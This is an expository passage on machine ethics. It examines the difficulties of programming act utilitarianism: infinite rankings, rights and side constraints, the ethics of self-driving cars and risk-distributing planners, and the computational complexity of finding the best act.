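A program is an explicit description, so nobody can write one and prove that it ranks all infinite streams as Svensson's conditions require. Faster computers would not change this. But a designer who drops any one of the requirements has other options.

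The first is to accept an incomplete ranking, such as the overtaking criterion. Another is to give up equal treatment, as discounting does.

Weakening Pareto can also make an explicit ranking possible, but the ranking may be of little use. If each generation's level of wellbeing can only be 0 or 1, Zame's weaker condition allows a program to put the stream of all 1s first and rank all other streams as equal. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) proves that under a stronger condition, which covers improvements for nearly all generations, an explicit complete ranking exists if and only if there are finitely many possible levels. Ranking by long-run average is one example, but it never favours helping only a finite number of generations. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) gives an explicit formula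 for some other sets of levels, again with a weakened Pareto condition.

The most practical option is to rank fewer streams. The impossibility results cover every infinite stream, including patternless ones that no program could store. Suppose every stream a program considers eventually repeats, as the two in the table do. The program can then compare two streams by their averages over a full cycle and, if these are equal, check whether one stream's lead is positive on average. This rule is complete and explicit, and it satisfies both equal treatment and Pareto. It ranks the streams in the table equally, because both average 1 and the lead averages 0. The results of Zame and Lauwers therefore count against a very general formal version of the theory, but not against every version a machine might use. They also do not address the problem of people without a natural order.

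### Hypothetical retrospection

In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) programmed an alternative to maximising expected value, using a procedure devised by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The agent imagines looking back on its decision from the end of each possible outcome, and seeks an act it could defend from all of them.

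In Hansson's example, the agent can take an apple or toss a coin that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads and nothing on tails. If it takes the apple, it can regret missing a good chance of something far better. If it tosses the coin and loses, it can still defend the decision, because the chance was worth taking. The procedure therefore selects the coin toss.

The program treats each outcome as an argument that the act leading to it was acceptable. In the utilitarian version, an outcome of another act defeats this argument if that outcome has greater utility and the other act's expected utility is at least as high. The program selects an act with no defeated arguments. If every act has a defeated argument, it selects the act whose undefeated outcomes have the greatest total probability.

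With ordinary utilities, if a single act has the greatest expected utility, this always selects it. No other act can defeat its arguments, because none has an expected utility as high. Every other act has at least one defeated argument, because its worst outcome must be worse than the winning act's best outcome.

In Kolker and colleagues' test, a university library's program can use other students' borrowing records to recommend a book to a student the night before an exam. The recommendation raises the student's chance of passing from 0.3 to 0.54, but there is a 0.05 chance that the other students will discover that their records were used. If passing is worth 1 and discovery −1, recommending the book has an expected utility of 0.54 − 0.05 = 0.49, against 0.3 for making no recommendation, so the program recommends it. If discovery is worth −5, the expected utility of recommending falls to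 0.29, and the program makes no recommendation.

The utilitarian version would therefore give Pascal's wallet to the mugger. Keeping the wallet looks like a mistake compared with the outcome in which Pascal receives 10^18 happy days, and he cannot defend that choice by saying that it had the higher expected utility.

Kolker and colleagues also allow some goods to belong to a higher class, whose utilities outrank any in a lower class. They put the holiday in a higher class than the apple because no number of apples seems to equal it. This makes the problem worse, because the program would give up a lifetime's supply of apples for a 1 in 10^20 chance of the holiday. Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that higher classes take priority however small the probability.

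*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to sequences of acts. It plans over a fixed, finite number of steps. This avoids infinite streams, but it also leaves out anything that happens after the last step. The utilitarian part of the method still calculates expected utility.

Hansson did not specify how to compare outcomes, so this result comes from the formal version rather than from his procedure. A person using his procedure informally might say that losing a wallet for such a remote chance is indefensible in retrospect. But a program that always applied this judgment, however large the promised payoff, would be timid or non-transitive, and would face the objections that Beckstead and Thomas raise.

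## Rights, promises and harm done as a means

The objections so far concern how to rank outcomes. Others would remain even if everyone agreed on the ranking, because they concern what the agent does to bring the best outcome about. The standard example is the transplant case, which Grau (2010) discusses in *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*. As an argument against act utilitarianism, it runs as follows:

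1. An act is right if and only if no available act produces more total wellbeing.
2. A surgeon can either kill a healthy person and use his organs to save five patients, or let the five die.
3. All six would have equally good lives, nobody will ever find out, and the operation has no other effects.
4. So operating produces more total wellbeing, and by premise 1 it is right.
5. But operating is wrong.
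6. Therefore premise 1 is false.

The reasoning is valid, so a utilitarian has to reject a premise. Some reject premise 5. They say our horror comes from real hospitals, where no surgeon could be sure of success or secrecy, and is a poor guide to a case in which she is sure of both. The warning is reasonable, but many people who accept every stipulation still think the operation is murder.

HERA's trolley example also sets one death against five, yet many people would throw the switch, so the numbers alone cannot explain the reaction to the surgeon. One common explanation is that the surgeon uses her victim as a means. Diverting the trolley would save the five even if nobody were on the side track, but the surgeon needs the healthy person's organs to save her patients. A value function that counts only deaths gives both cases the same score. To distinguish them, a program needs to represent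 which events cause which, as HERA's models do.

### Innocent people and broken promises

The philosopher H. J. McCloskey imagined a sheriff who can prevent riots that would kill hundreds only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Smart conceded, in his half of Smart and Williams, that a utilitarian would have to approve if the facts really were as described, and that he was unhappy about this.

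Smart was more comfortable with broken promises. In his 1956 example, a man dying on a desert island makes his companion promise to give his gold to a jockey club, but once home, the companion gives it to a hospital. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it can't weaken anyone's trust, and Smart thought the companion acted rightly. He found the duty to keep promises too dependent on social convention to be an ultimate principle. Fewer people share the critics' intuition here than in the transplant case, so the example is weaker evidence against the theory.

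### Jim and George

In the two cases that Williams made famous, someone else will do the harm if the agent refuses. George is a chemist with poor health, small children and no job. A colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he declines, the post will go to a man who will pursue the research more zealously. Jim is a botanist who wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers him, as a guest, the privilege of shooting one villager himself. If Jim accepts, the other nineteen will go free, and if he refuses, a soldier will shoot all twenty.

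Act utilitarianism implies that George should take the job and Jim should shoot. Williams thought the first answer wrong and the second probably right, but he objected that the theory makes both obvious. He traced this to a doctrine he called negative responsibility, which holds that anyone who knowingly passes up the better outcome is responsible for the worse one, even if another person brings it about. The formula for expected value leads to this doctrine because it counts Pedro's shots as a consequence of Jim's refusal, just as it would count a rockfall. The term *P*(*o* | *a*) does not distinguish outcomes that depend on someone else's decision from those that don't.

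Williams's other charge concerns integrity. People build their lives around commitments, such as George's opposition to these weapons. A utilitarian George has to treat his commitment as one source of satisfaction among many, and drop it whenever, given other people's plans, doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. Giving more weight to George's distress does not answer the charge. He feels distress because he thinks the work is wrong, and if he came to see the feeling as merely unpleasant, it would count for little against everyone else's interests.

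The philosopher Peter Railton replied that a utilitarian can keep the theory as a criterion of rightness and still form commitments without constantly recalculating whether to keep them. Grau answers that the theory still has to justify each commitment by its contribution to the total good, which is the kind of justification Williams found alienating.

### Whether a robot has integrity to lose

Grau doubts that the integrity objection applies to robots, because a robot's designer largely decides whether it has projects that could conflict with the general good. Grau adds that it might be wrong to build a robot with a life of its own and then require it to set that life aside.

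Grau's examples come from the film *I, Robot* (2004), in which a robot can try to rescue either a policeman, with a 45% chance of success, or a girl, with an 11% chance. The robot saves the policeman, who never forgives it. Grau considers whether it undervalued the girl's longer future. For a utilitarian, trying to save her would have been right only if she had more than about 4.1 times (0.45 / 0.11) as much future wellbeing as the policeman. If he had 40 good years left, she would need about 164, so his complaint has to be that the robot calculated at all.

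This removes the objection on the agent's behalf but not the one on behalf of the people it affects, since the organ donor dies whether a human or a robot operates. Grau cites John Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism ignores the distinction between persons, because it lets some people's gains make up for suffering imposed on others. Grau concludes that robots should not treat humans as utilitarians would, although they might treat one another that way if they were sentient but lacked individual identities.

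Part of Williams's objection to negative responsibility also still holds. He complained that other people's projects, including bad ones, determine what a utilitarian must do. The captain could get a utilitarian robot to shoot anyone he chose by threatening to shoot two people if it refused, and the threat would be credible because he could carry it out by ordinary means.

### Counting lost trust

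Defenders often reject premise 3. Patients would avoid hospitals if surgeons killed people for their organs, and the resulting deaths would outweigh the lives saved. Suppose discovery would lead to 1,000 deaths. The operation saves a net four lives, so with a probability *q* of discovery its expected value is 4 − 1,000*q* lives. The operation is wrong if *q* is above 0.4%.

This explains why a utilitarian should not operate in a real hospital. But by the same reasoning, a surgeon who is 99.7% sure of secrecy should go ahead, and a program that follows it can raise the score of a killing by hiding the evidence. Williams also noticed that defenders accept weaker evidence for side effects when these support the conventional verdict. Few of them would otherwise believe that a single lie makes people in general less truthful.

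Some count the agent's guilt or the distress of onlookers among an act's harms. Williams replied that a utilitarian should think such feelings irrational if the act is otherwise best, and that counting irrational feelings has alarming results. Suppose 100,000 prejudiced citizens each lose 0.1 units of wellbeing from living alongside a minority of 500, and expelling the minority would take 10 units from each of its members. Expulsion would then add 10,000 units and remove 5,000, a net gain of 5,000. A utilitarian can avoid this result by ignoring feelings that rest on anti-utilitarian beliefs, but would then have to ignore the agent's guilt too.

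### Rule utilitarianism

Another repair replaces premise 1. A rule utilitarian compares rules, and a rule that let surgeons kill for organs would do great harm even if they seldom used it. Harsanyi, who proved the aggregation theorem, favoured this version. He argued that a moral code also does good through the expectations it creates, since people can make plans only if they know others will respect their rights and keep their promises. In 2000 the philosopher Brad Hooker proposed judging acts by the code that would have the best expected consequences if nearly everyone in each new generation accepted it. In his view, an act is wrong if that code forbids it, and the burden of teaching a code counts against it.

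Both versions forbid the transplant, regardless of the risk that this particular surgeon will be caught. But they may not stay distinct from act utilitarianism. David Lyons argued that whenever breaking a rule would do more good, a better rule would include an exception for that kind of case. "Never kill patients" would become "never kill patients unless this saves five others and nobody finds out". Smart thought the only adequate rule would be to maximise probable benefit, because no list of exceptions can cover every unforeseen case.

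Hooker can reply that people could not learn so many exceptions and would misuse them, and that knowing about this one would frighten patients. The first part is weak for machines, which can very easily copy a long list of exceptions. The second part still applies, because the exception would be in every copy of the program, and anyone who read the code would have reason to avoid all the hospitals that used it.

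Smart also accused rule utilitarians of "rule worship". If a rule is meant to make people's lives go better, it seems irrational to follow it when breaking it would do more good. Rule utilitarians answer that things would go worse if everyone broke the rule, but Smart pointed out that some people could break it while others follow it. A lawn, for example, survives if a few people walk on it. Brad Hooker avoids the charge by defending his theory instead on the grounds that it fits and explains our moral convictions. But someone who accepts it for this reason has given up the idea that made utilitarianism attractive, that only good consequences matter in the end.

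### Putting rights into the value function

A designer could keep maximisation but count killing as bad in itself. Suppose each death scores −1 and each killing a further −10. Operating then scores −11 and letting the five die scores −5, so the surgeon refuses. With twelve patients, however, letting them die scores −12, so she operates.

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, J. N. Hooker (not the rule utilitarian) and Kim find the same fault in the Andersons' system of weighted duties. In their example, a company's false testimony sends a manager to prison and raises the share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain 1 unit, violating her autonomy has to score −10,001 for the system to forbid the testimony. With one shareholder, −2 would be enough. The wrong done to her is the same in both cases, so it is hard to see why its weight should depend on how many people profit.

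A penalty on all killings also fails to capture the rule, accepted by most people, against killing even to prevent two killings. With the scores above, one killing totals −11 and two total −22, so an agent should kill once to prevent the two. Nozick called this approach a "utilitarianism of rights" because it aims to minimise violations of rights.

No other choice of numbers helps if all agents share one value function. Let *X* be the outcome in which Ben kills one person and nobody else kills, and let *Y* be the outcome in which Carla and Dev each kill one person and Ben kills nobody.

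- In one situation, Ben can stop Carla and Dev only by killing someone himself, so he has to choose between *X* and *Y*. The prohibition requires *Y*, so *V*(*Y*) must be greater than *V*(*X*).
- In another, the choice is Carla's. If she kills, Dev will follow her example, and if she refrains, Ben will kill. The prohibition requires her to refrain, so *V*(*X*) must be greater than *V*(*Y*).

No function satisfies both. The philosophers James Dreier and Douglas Portmore therefore let the ranking differ between agents, so that Ben's gives extra weight to killings by Ben and Carla's to killings by Carla. Rewriting a theory of duties as an instruction to bring about the best outcome on some ranking is called consequentialising. This is easy to do for a machine, because a robot can have its own value function.

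A ranking that counts Ben's own killings as worse than other people's can still favour killing. Suppose Ben planted a bomb yesterday that will kill two people, and he can stop it only by killing a third. His ranking favours killing the third person because that reduces the number of people he kills. To forbid this, the ranking must give extra weight to what he does now, so it must change from one moment to the next. Any finite penalty for killing will also be outweighed when enough lives are at stake. An infinite penalty would forbid Ben to drive, since driving always carries some risk of killing someone.

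Campbell Brown, another philosopher, proved in 2011 that some theories cannot be consequentialised at all if the ranking has to be the same for everyone. A theory that always selects the best outcome on one ranking must meet three conditions:

- **Agent neutrality.** Two agents who face the same possible outcomes have the same right choices.
- **No moral dilemmas.** At least one option is always right.
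- **Dominance.** If *X* is right and *Y* is wrong when both are available, *Y* is never right when *X* is available.

The prohibition on killing violates the first, and a common view about rescue violates the third. Suppose you can save one child only by losing both arms. Most people think you may do it or refuse. If you could also save a second child without further injury, then on the common view you may still refuse, but saving only one is wrong. Adding the option to save both therefore makes saving one wrong but leaves refusing right, and no single ranking of these outcomes gives that result.

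Smart would have objected to the method even where it works. He wrote that if "the state of having just kept a promise" can count as a good consequence, then anyone who thinks we should keep promises because they are promises is a utilitarian. A programmer may not mind, because the value function only has to produce the right choices, but someone must already know those choices to set the numbers.

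### Constraints before maximisation

Nozick instead proposed side constraints, limits on what an agent may do that hold even when breaking them would have better consequences. To apply them, the program removes the forbidden acts from *A* and then chooses the remaining act with the greatest expected value.

Hooker and Kim formalise a version of this. An act must pass two tests before its utility matters. The generalisation test is close to the one in Singh's Kantian program. The autonomy test forbids acts that interfere with other people's plans, unless those plans already allow for the interference. For example, someone who plans to cross the road when no cars are coming has no complaint if a bystander pulls her out of the path of a car. The surgeon fails the autonomy test because killing the healthy person interferes with all of that person's plans, while letting the five die interferes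 with none of theirs. The verdict doesn't depend on the number of patients, so the false testimony against the manager is also wrong however many shareholders there are.

Absolute constraints are the most direct repair of the transplant case, but they have trouble with risk. Hooker and Kim's formula forbids an act only if the agent is rationally bound to believe that it interferes with someone's plans. Read literally, it lets a driver overtake with a 30% chance of killing a cyclist, because he need not believe that he will hit her. A stricter test that forbade any chance of interference would forbid driving altogether, so a designer has to set a limit somewhere between the two. Absolute constraints also hold when a million people will die unless the agent kills one, and most people would want an exception in that case. And if every available act breaks some constraint, the agent has no permitted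 acts left to choose the best from, as with Limarga and colleagues' harm-based principles.

*A Model for Regulating of Ethical Preferences in Machine Ethics*, by Baniasadi, Parent and colleagues, combines duty and utility in a logic of what agents bring about. One of its operators marks the choices that duty favours, and the other, due to the philosopher John Horty, marks those that are best by utility. One choice beats another if each of its possible outcomes is at least as good as every one of the other's, and at least one is better than one of the other's.

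If only deaths count towards the score and the transplant is certain to succeed, operating scores −1 and refusing scores −5, so the surgeon ought to operate. If there is any chance that all six will die, operating could score −1 or −6. Neither choice is then better than the other, so both are optimal. This operator ignores probabilities, so the result is the same whether the chance of failure is one in two or one in a billion. The duty operator can forbid the operation, but only if a designer has already specified that duty rules it out.

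### What people want from self-driving cars

Automated vehicles turn these puzzles into an engineering question. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of Americans about a car that could save pedestrians only by sacrificing its passenger or a bystander. The results are ratings or points out of 100, except in the first two surveys.

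| Survey | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved for one pedestrian, and more as the number rose |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy the car, if a family member may be riding with you? | Median 19 if it minimises deaths, 50 if it protects passengers |
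| 4 | 267 | How many points does a car deserve that kills its passenger to save ten? | Median 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars, 33 for one's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average below 50 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | Would you consider buying a car under such a law? | Median 21 with the law, 59 without it |

Most people approved of utilitarian cars but wanted to ride in cars that protect their passengers. The questions were hypothetical and left out all uncertainty, and the researchers warned that attitudes to such a new issue might change.

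They also pointed out that a law requiring utilitarian cars could lead to more deaths by putting buyers off. Suppose that self-driving cars would cut road deaths from 1,000 a year to 100, and that sacrificing passengers when necessary would save five more lives a year. If the law delayed the switch to self-driving cars by one year, 900 more people would die, and the law would take 180 years to save that many. A utilitarian regulator should then allow cars that protect their passengers. This is consistent with utilitarianism, because the best rule for a car depends on whether people will buy it.

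### The German rules

The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a 14-member panel appointed by Germany's transport minister, drew up 20 rules for automated driving. A car must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people, and it may not select victims by age, sex or health. Rule 9 also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but under the same rule general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

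The commission reconciled these by reasoning that a program that lowers the risk to every road user equally is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who the victims will be, much like compulsory vaccination. Germany's constitutional court has ruled out shooting down a hijacked plane, but in TUM's *World’s first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, the commission member Christoph Lütge says that case is different because the people on the plane are already identifiable.

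This argument proves more than the commission wanted. In 1975 John Harris, the philosopher who made the "double jeopardy" objection, described a "survival lottery" that picks healthy people at random and uses their organs to save others. Suppose that five people in every 10,000 would otherwise die each year for lack of an organ, and that one donor can save all five. The lottery cuts everyone's risk from 5 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, and nobody knows in advance who will lose. If lower risk for all justifies the car's program, it seems to justify the lottery too. The commission can avoid that conclusion only by appealing to its separate principle that nobody has a duty to die for others, which is a side constraint that does not follow from the argument about risk.

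The commission could not agree on cases where several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save. Jim's villagers are in that position, but the surgeon's healthy victim is not. This may be why even Williams thought Jim should probably shoot.

### A planner that distributes risk

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner for ordinary driving as well as emergencies. At each moment it generates many possible paths and estimates the risk each path poses to each road user. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The harm estimate comes from American crash data and depends on mass, speed, angle and point of impact, but not on who the person is.

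The planner first sets aside paths that exceed a maximum acceptable risk, unless there is no alternative. It might stay behind a cyclist for this reason instead of overtaking. Among acceptable paths it minimises the combined cost of risk, delay and discomfort, and if no path is acceptable it considers only risk. The risk cost is:

*w*₁ × average risk + *w*₂ × average difference in risk + *w*₃ × (greatest harm)^γ − *w*₁ × responsibility

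The average is the utilitarian term. The second term favours equality between each pair of road users. The third is based on the harm to the worst-off person, regardless of its probability, so the exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks it to a comparable size. When γ is 8, a harm of 0.5 falls to about 0.004. The last term reduces the weight given to people who create the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules.

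Suppose one path gives the passenger, a cyclist and an oncoming driver risks of 1, 10 and 1 in a thousand, and another gives them 5, 4 and 5. The first path has the lower average risk, 4 against 4.7, but the average difference between any two people's risks is 6, against 0.7 on the second. With equal weights and the same greatest harm on both paths, the planner takes the second, which lowers the cyclist's risk from 10 to 4 in a thousand.

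The equality term can also lead the planner to raise one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. With only two people, risks of 1 and 10 give a cost of 5.5 + 9 = 14.5, while risks of 10 and 10 give 10 + 0 = 10, so the planner would choose to make the passenger's risk ten times higher. Giving equality less than half the weight of the average would prevent this in the two-person case. The responsibility term, as printed, is also faulty, because the formula divides by the number of road users when it calculates the average risk but not when it adds up the reductions for responsibility. With four road users, putting anyone who was half responsible in more danger would then lower the cost. Geisslinger and colleagues' explanation implies that they meant to divide, so this looks like a slip in the notation, but a car programmed with the printed formula would favour endangering jaywalkers.

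They compared their planner, with equal weights, to a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic, their planner exposed the car to about as much risk as the selfish one did and exposed others to much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The evidence from actual collisions was weaker, because there were few of them and the harm to other road users was similar under both planners. The simulated road users did not react to the car, so the test left out responsibility.

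The planner still has the problem of offsetting. Suppose it must hit either one person or five, with certain and equal harm to each person hit. Both paths exceed the maximum acceptable risk, so only the risk cost counts. The equality and worst-off terms are the same for both paths, but the average term is 1/6 for hitting the one and 5/6 for hitting the five, so the planner hits the one unless responsibility differs.

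### Developers and regulators in 2026

Many developers dismiss such cases. In Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), David Twohig, a former director at Waymo, argues that engineers design self-driving cars never to get into a trolley problem, because the cars do not react too late as people do. Better anticipation will make dilemmas rarer, but even a car that never meets one has to divide risk between a cyclist and oncoming traffic when it chooses how much room to leave each.

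Recent regulation of driverless cars mostly concerns how safe they must be and who is responsible for them. Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, which include common safety requirements. Tort's *Regulating and insuring automated driving* (2026) explains that a British act of 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how the car drives itself. In America, the proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers to submit detailed "safety cases" but would not change who is liable for crashes. The bill passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11, according to National Law Review's *Self-Driving Vehicles*.

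*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) notes that it is still mainly up to the designer to balance safety against other aims. The paper tests a planner that can minimise risk from the point of view of any road user or of all of them together. The collective version reduced overall risk the most and left the car at slightly higher risk, which the paper finds consistent with how people drive. The collective version could also save time by driving more assertively when other road users saw little danger from it. Many people in Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys wanted their car to put them first, and such buyers would have a reason to choose a different one.

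## How much computation the theory demands

Even if everyone agreed on what a self-driving car should value, its planner would still have to find the best path before the car reached a cyclist. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) examines how the computation needed to find the best act grows with the number of acts. To separate this from the problems of measurement and prediction, he first assumes the agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that returns the value of any act's outcome in a single step.

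### Counting plans

If the agent will perform only one of *n* acts, it queries the oracle about each in turn and keeps the best so far. Stenseke's program does this in 3 + 5*n* steps, so ten times as many acts take about ten times as long. The problem is therefore tractable, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

The computation becomes harder when the agent can do several things, because the value of two acts together may not equal the sum of their separate values. In Stenseke's example, sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple at a salad bar are each delicious but horrible together. Ana could start the stranger's car or phone a garage, and either would help, but if she does both, a mechanic drives out for nothing. The agent therefore has to evaluate every combination. Each act is either in the plan or not, so *n* possible acts give 2^*n* − 1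 plans, excluding the empty one.

The order of acts can matter too, as it did for the robot that had to evacuate the building before fighting the fire. If no act is repeated, *n* acts can form about *e* × *n*! ordered plans, where *e* is about 2.718 and *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*.

| Acts available | Plans of one act | Plans if order doesn't matter | Plans if order matters |
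|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 20 | 1,048,575 | about 6.6 × 10^18 |

At a billion plans a second, a computer gets through the million unordered plans in about a thousandth of a second, but needs about 210 years for the ordered ones. Faster hardware helps less than one might expect. In the same time, a computer a thousand times as fast could handle about ten more acts if order doesn't matter, and only two more if it does. (Stenseke writes that at a billion salads a second, a bar with 60 ingredients would take 37 billion years. It would take 37 years. The longer figure is for one salad a second.)

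A designer can keep the number of plans small by limiting their length. With 20 possible acts and at most two per plan, there are 210 unordered plans and 400 ordered ones. But the program will miss any good plan that needs three or more acts.

### Value functions with structure

These counts assume an arbitrary value function, for which knowing the values of some plans doesn't help predict the values of others. The program must then evaluate every plan to be sure of finding the best one, because any plan it skips could be the best.

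An arbitrary value function requires exhaustive search whether or not P equals NP, although Stenseke partly explains the search by the conjecture that they are not equal. The conjecture matters when the value function has a short formula. P is the class of tractable yes-or-no problems. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has evidence that a program can check in a tractable number of steps. "Is there a delivery route shorter than 100 kilometres?" is in NP, because anyone can add up the distances on a proposed route. Nobody knows whether every problem in NP is also in P.

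A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding the best plan is NP-hard for short formulas in general, so no method is fast for all of them unless P equals NP.

Some formulas can be much easier to maximise. If the acts don't interact, the value of a plan is the sum of the values of its acts, and the program includes every act with a positive value. With 20 acts, it evaluates 20 acts instead of about a million plans. Another common pattern is diminishing returns, where each act adds less the more the agent has already done. Suppose no act does harm and the agent has time for only five. It can begin with the most useful act and keep adding whichever act then helps most. Mathematicians proved in 1978 that this method always achieves at least 63% of the best possible value.

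Large problems can also be manageable even when the general problem is NP-hard. For example, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes the search for the shortest round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden. Keld Helsgaun found a route in March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no route could be shorter by more than 69 units out of 855,597, or less than 0.01%. They finished proving that Helsgaun's route was the shortest in May 2004, after the equivalent of 85 years' work by one computer. A driver delivering medicine should have set off in March. Judged by actual consequences, Helsgaun's route would have been the right choice, although nobody could have known it yet.

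### Inference and planning under uncertainty

A real agent has no oracle, so it has to work out the probable effects of its acts. A standard tool for this is a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, together with the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. Stenseke draws one for a trolley case with eight yes-or-no variables, including whether today is a public holiday, whether the train operators are stressed, whether a trolley has run away and whether it will hit five people. The agent might want to know the probability that the trolley will hit the five, given that today is a holiday.

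Eight binary variables have 2^8 = 256 combinations, and 60 have about 10^18. If the variables form a chain in which each affects only the next, a program can work along it one link at a time, which takes a few hundred steps for 60 variables. But in general, calculating the exact probability is NP-hard, and so is approximating it to a guaranteed accuracy.

Approximation becomes tractable if the network contains no probabilities close to zero. That assumption is unsafe for a program whose value function has no upper limit, because a very unlikely outcome may decide its choice. Sparse connections also make inference faster, but Stenseke points out that a network simplified for speed may leave out causes that matter.

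Planning is also difficult because the agent often can't observe everything relevant. A care robot can hear Mr Smith describe his pain but can't feel it, so it may have to choose between helping him now and asking questions that would let it help him better later. If the number of future steps is unlimited, finding the best plan for such problems is undecidable, which means that no program can give the correct answer in every case, however much time and memory it has.

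This result concerns exact answers over an unlimited future, so it seems especially damaging to a theory that counts consequences until the end of time. An approximate answer doesn't require looking that far ahead if the program gives later steps less weight. If it discounts each step by a factor of 0.9 and no step is worth more than 1, everything after the first 100 steps is worth less than 0.0003 in total, so the program can ignore those steps and still come within 0.0003 of the best plan. But an act utilitarian rejects discounting because it makes later wellbeing count for less.

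Planning with partial information can require too much computation even when the number of steps is limited. The problem is then PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a tractable amount of memory and at least as hard as any problem in NP.

| Problem | Result | Could a fast general method exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan, arbitrary value function | 2^*n* − 1 evaluations | No |
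| Inference in a Bayesian network | NP-hard | Only if P = NP |
| Planning with partial information, limited future | PSPACE-complete | Only if P = PSPACE, which would make P = NP |
| Planning with partial information, unlimited future | Undecidable | No |

Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. That is true if a perfect machine must find the best act in problems of every kind and size. However, the same results apply to a company that maximises profit and to a human utilitarian, so they do not show that act utilitarianism is false as an account of what makes acts right. They also describe the worst case, and a machine that only chooses among a dozen treatments may never have to solve a hard problem.

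### What changed in 2026

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi put forward the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of setting true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof, found by an AI model, that the hypothesis is false. Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026) reports that OpenAI's algorithm also counts all the solutions in less than exponential time.

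Researchers had used the hypothesis to prove that many other problems have no fast solution, and those bounds no longer stand. In a result that bears directly on consequentialist machines, Johan Kwisthout and colleagues argued in 2010 that inference in Bayesian networks can be fast only if the variables are sparsely connected. Their proof assumed the hypothesis, so the question is open again. The results in the table do not depend on the hypothesis.

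A method that takes less than exponential time can still be far too slow. Suppose it takes 2^√*n* steps instead of 2^*n*. With 100 variables it needs about a thousand steps instead of 10^30, but with 10,000 variables it needs 10^30. Anthropic does not claim a practical speed-up in its paper. In The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026), Impagliazzo expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field, though he thinks later improvements might bring some.

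Practice was already ahead of the theory. Mediafax's *OpenAI anunță o descoperire surprinzătoare* quotes the computer scientist Ryan Williams as saying that people solve satisfiability problems all the time and fairly well, although the worst cases remain hard.

Whether P equals NP is still unknown. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that he was 97% confident in the conjecture that they differ, and that the October result lowered this to 95%. He raised it to 96% after the two companies proved an algebraic relative of the conjecture in November. If P does equal NP, inference might become much easier, but a program with an arbitrary value function would still have to check every plan.

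### Stopping at good enough

One response is to look for an act that is good enough instead of the best one. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that people have one overriding duty, to "satisfice" expected welfare, and that machines have the same duties as people. It concludes that a machine should be a satisficing hedonistic act utilitarian. The paper contrasts an imaginary machine of this kind, HedonMed, with EthEl, a robot the Andersons designed to remind an elderly patient to take her medicine. EthEl weighs several duties, including respect for the patient's autonomy, whereas HedonMed would count autonomy only for what it adds to welfare.

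Like Anderson and colleagues, the paper predicts that machines will follow the theory better than people do. It adds that a machine's advantage grows with the number of relevant facts. This is true when the machine only has to add up a longer list, but if the facts interact, there can be too many combinations for any machine to work through.

HedonMed's version of satisficing doesn't save much work either. It finds all the satisficing acts before choosing one, so it has to evaluate every act. A program saves time only if it stops at the first act that is good enough. Suppose one in a thousand of the million plans in the table passes the threshold. A program that tries plans at random will need about a thousand attempts on average. If only the best plan passes, it will need about half a million, and it can't determine in advance which case applies.

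The threshold is also a problem. The paper counts a decision as adequate if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. By that standard, Ana would not be allowed to stop for the stranger, because her friend would lose 3 units, even though the stranger would gain 10. The paper also ends by giving future machines only the duty to produce the greatest good, which again requires maximising.

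### Hare's two levels

A more useful feature of HedonMed comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare's version of multi-level utilitarianism. Hare distinguished a critical level, where someone with full information and enough time works out which act has the best consequences, from an intuitive level, where people follow rules that have generally worked well. In his interpretation of Hare, Gary Varner compares these rules to the instrument landing system that guides a pilot who can't see the runway.

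If HedonMed's internal clock shows that it cannot finish its calculation in time, it follows such a rule while it keeps calculating. Once it has an answer, it follows that instead.

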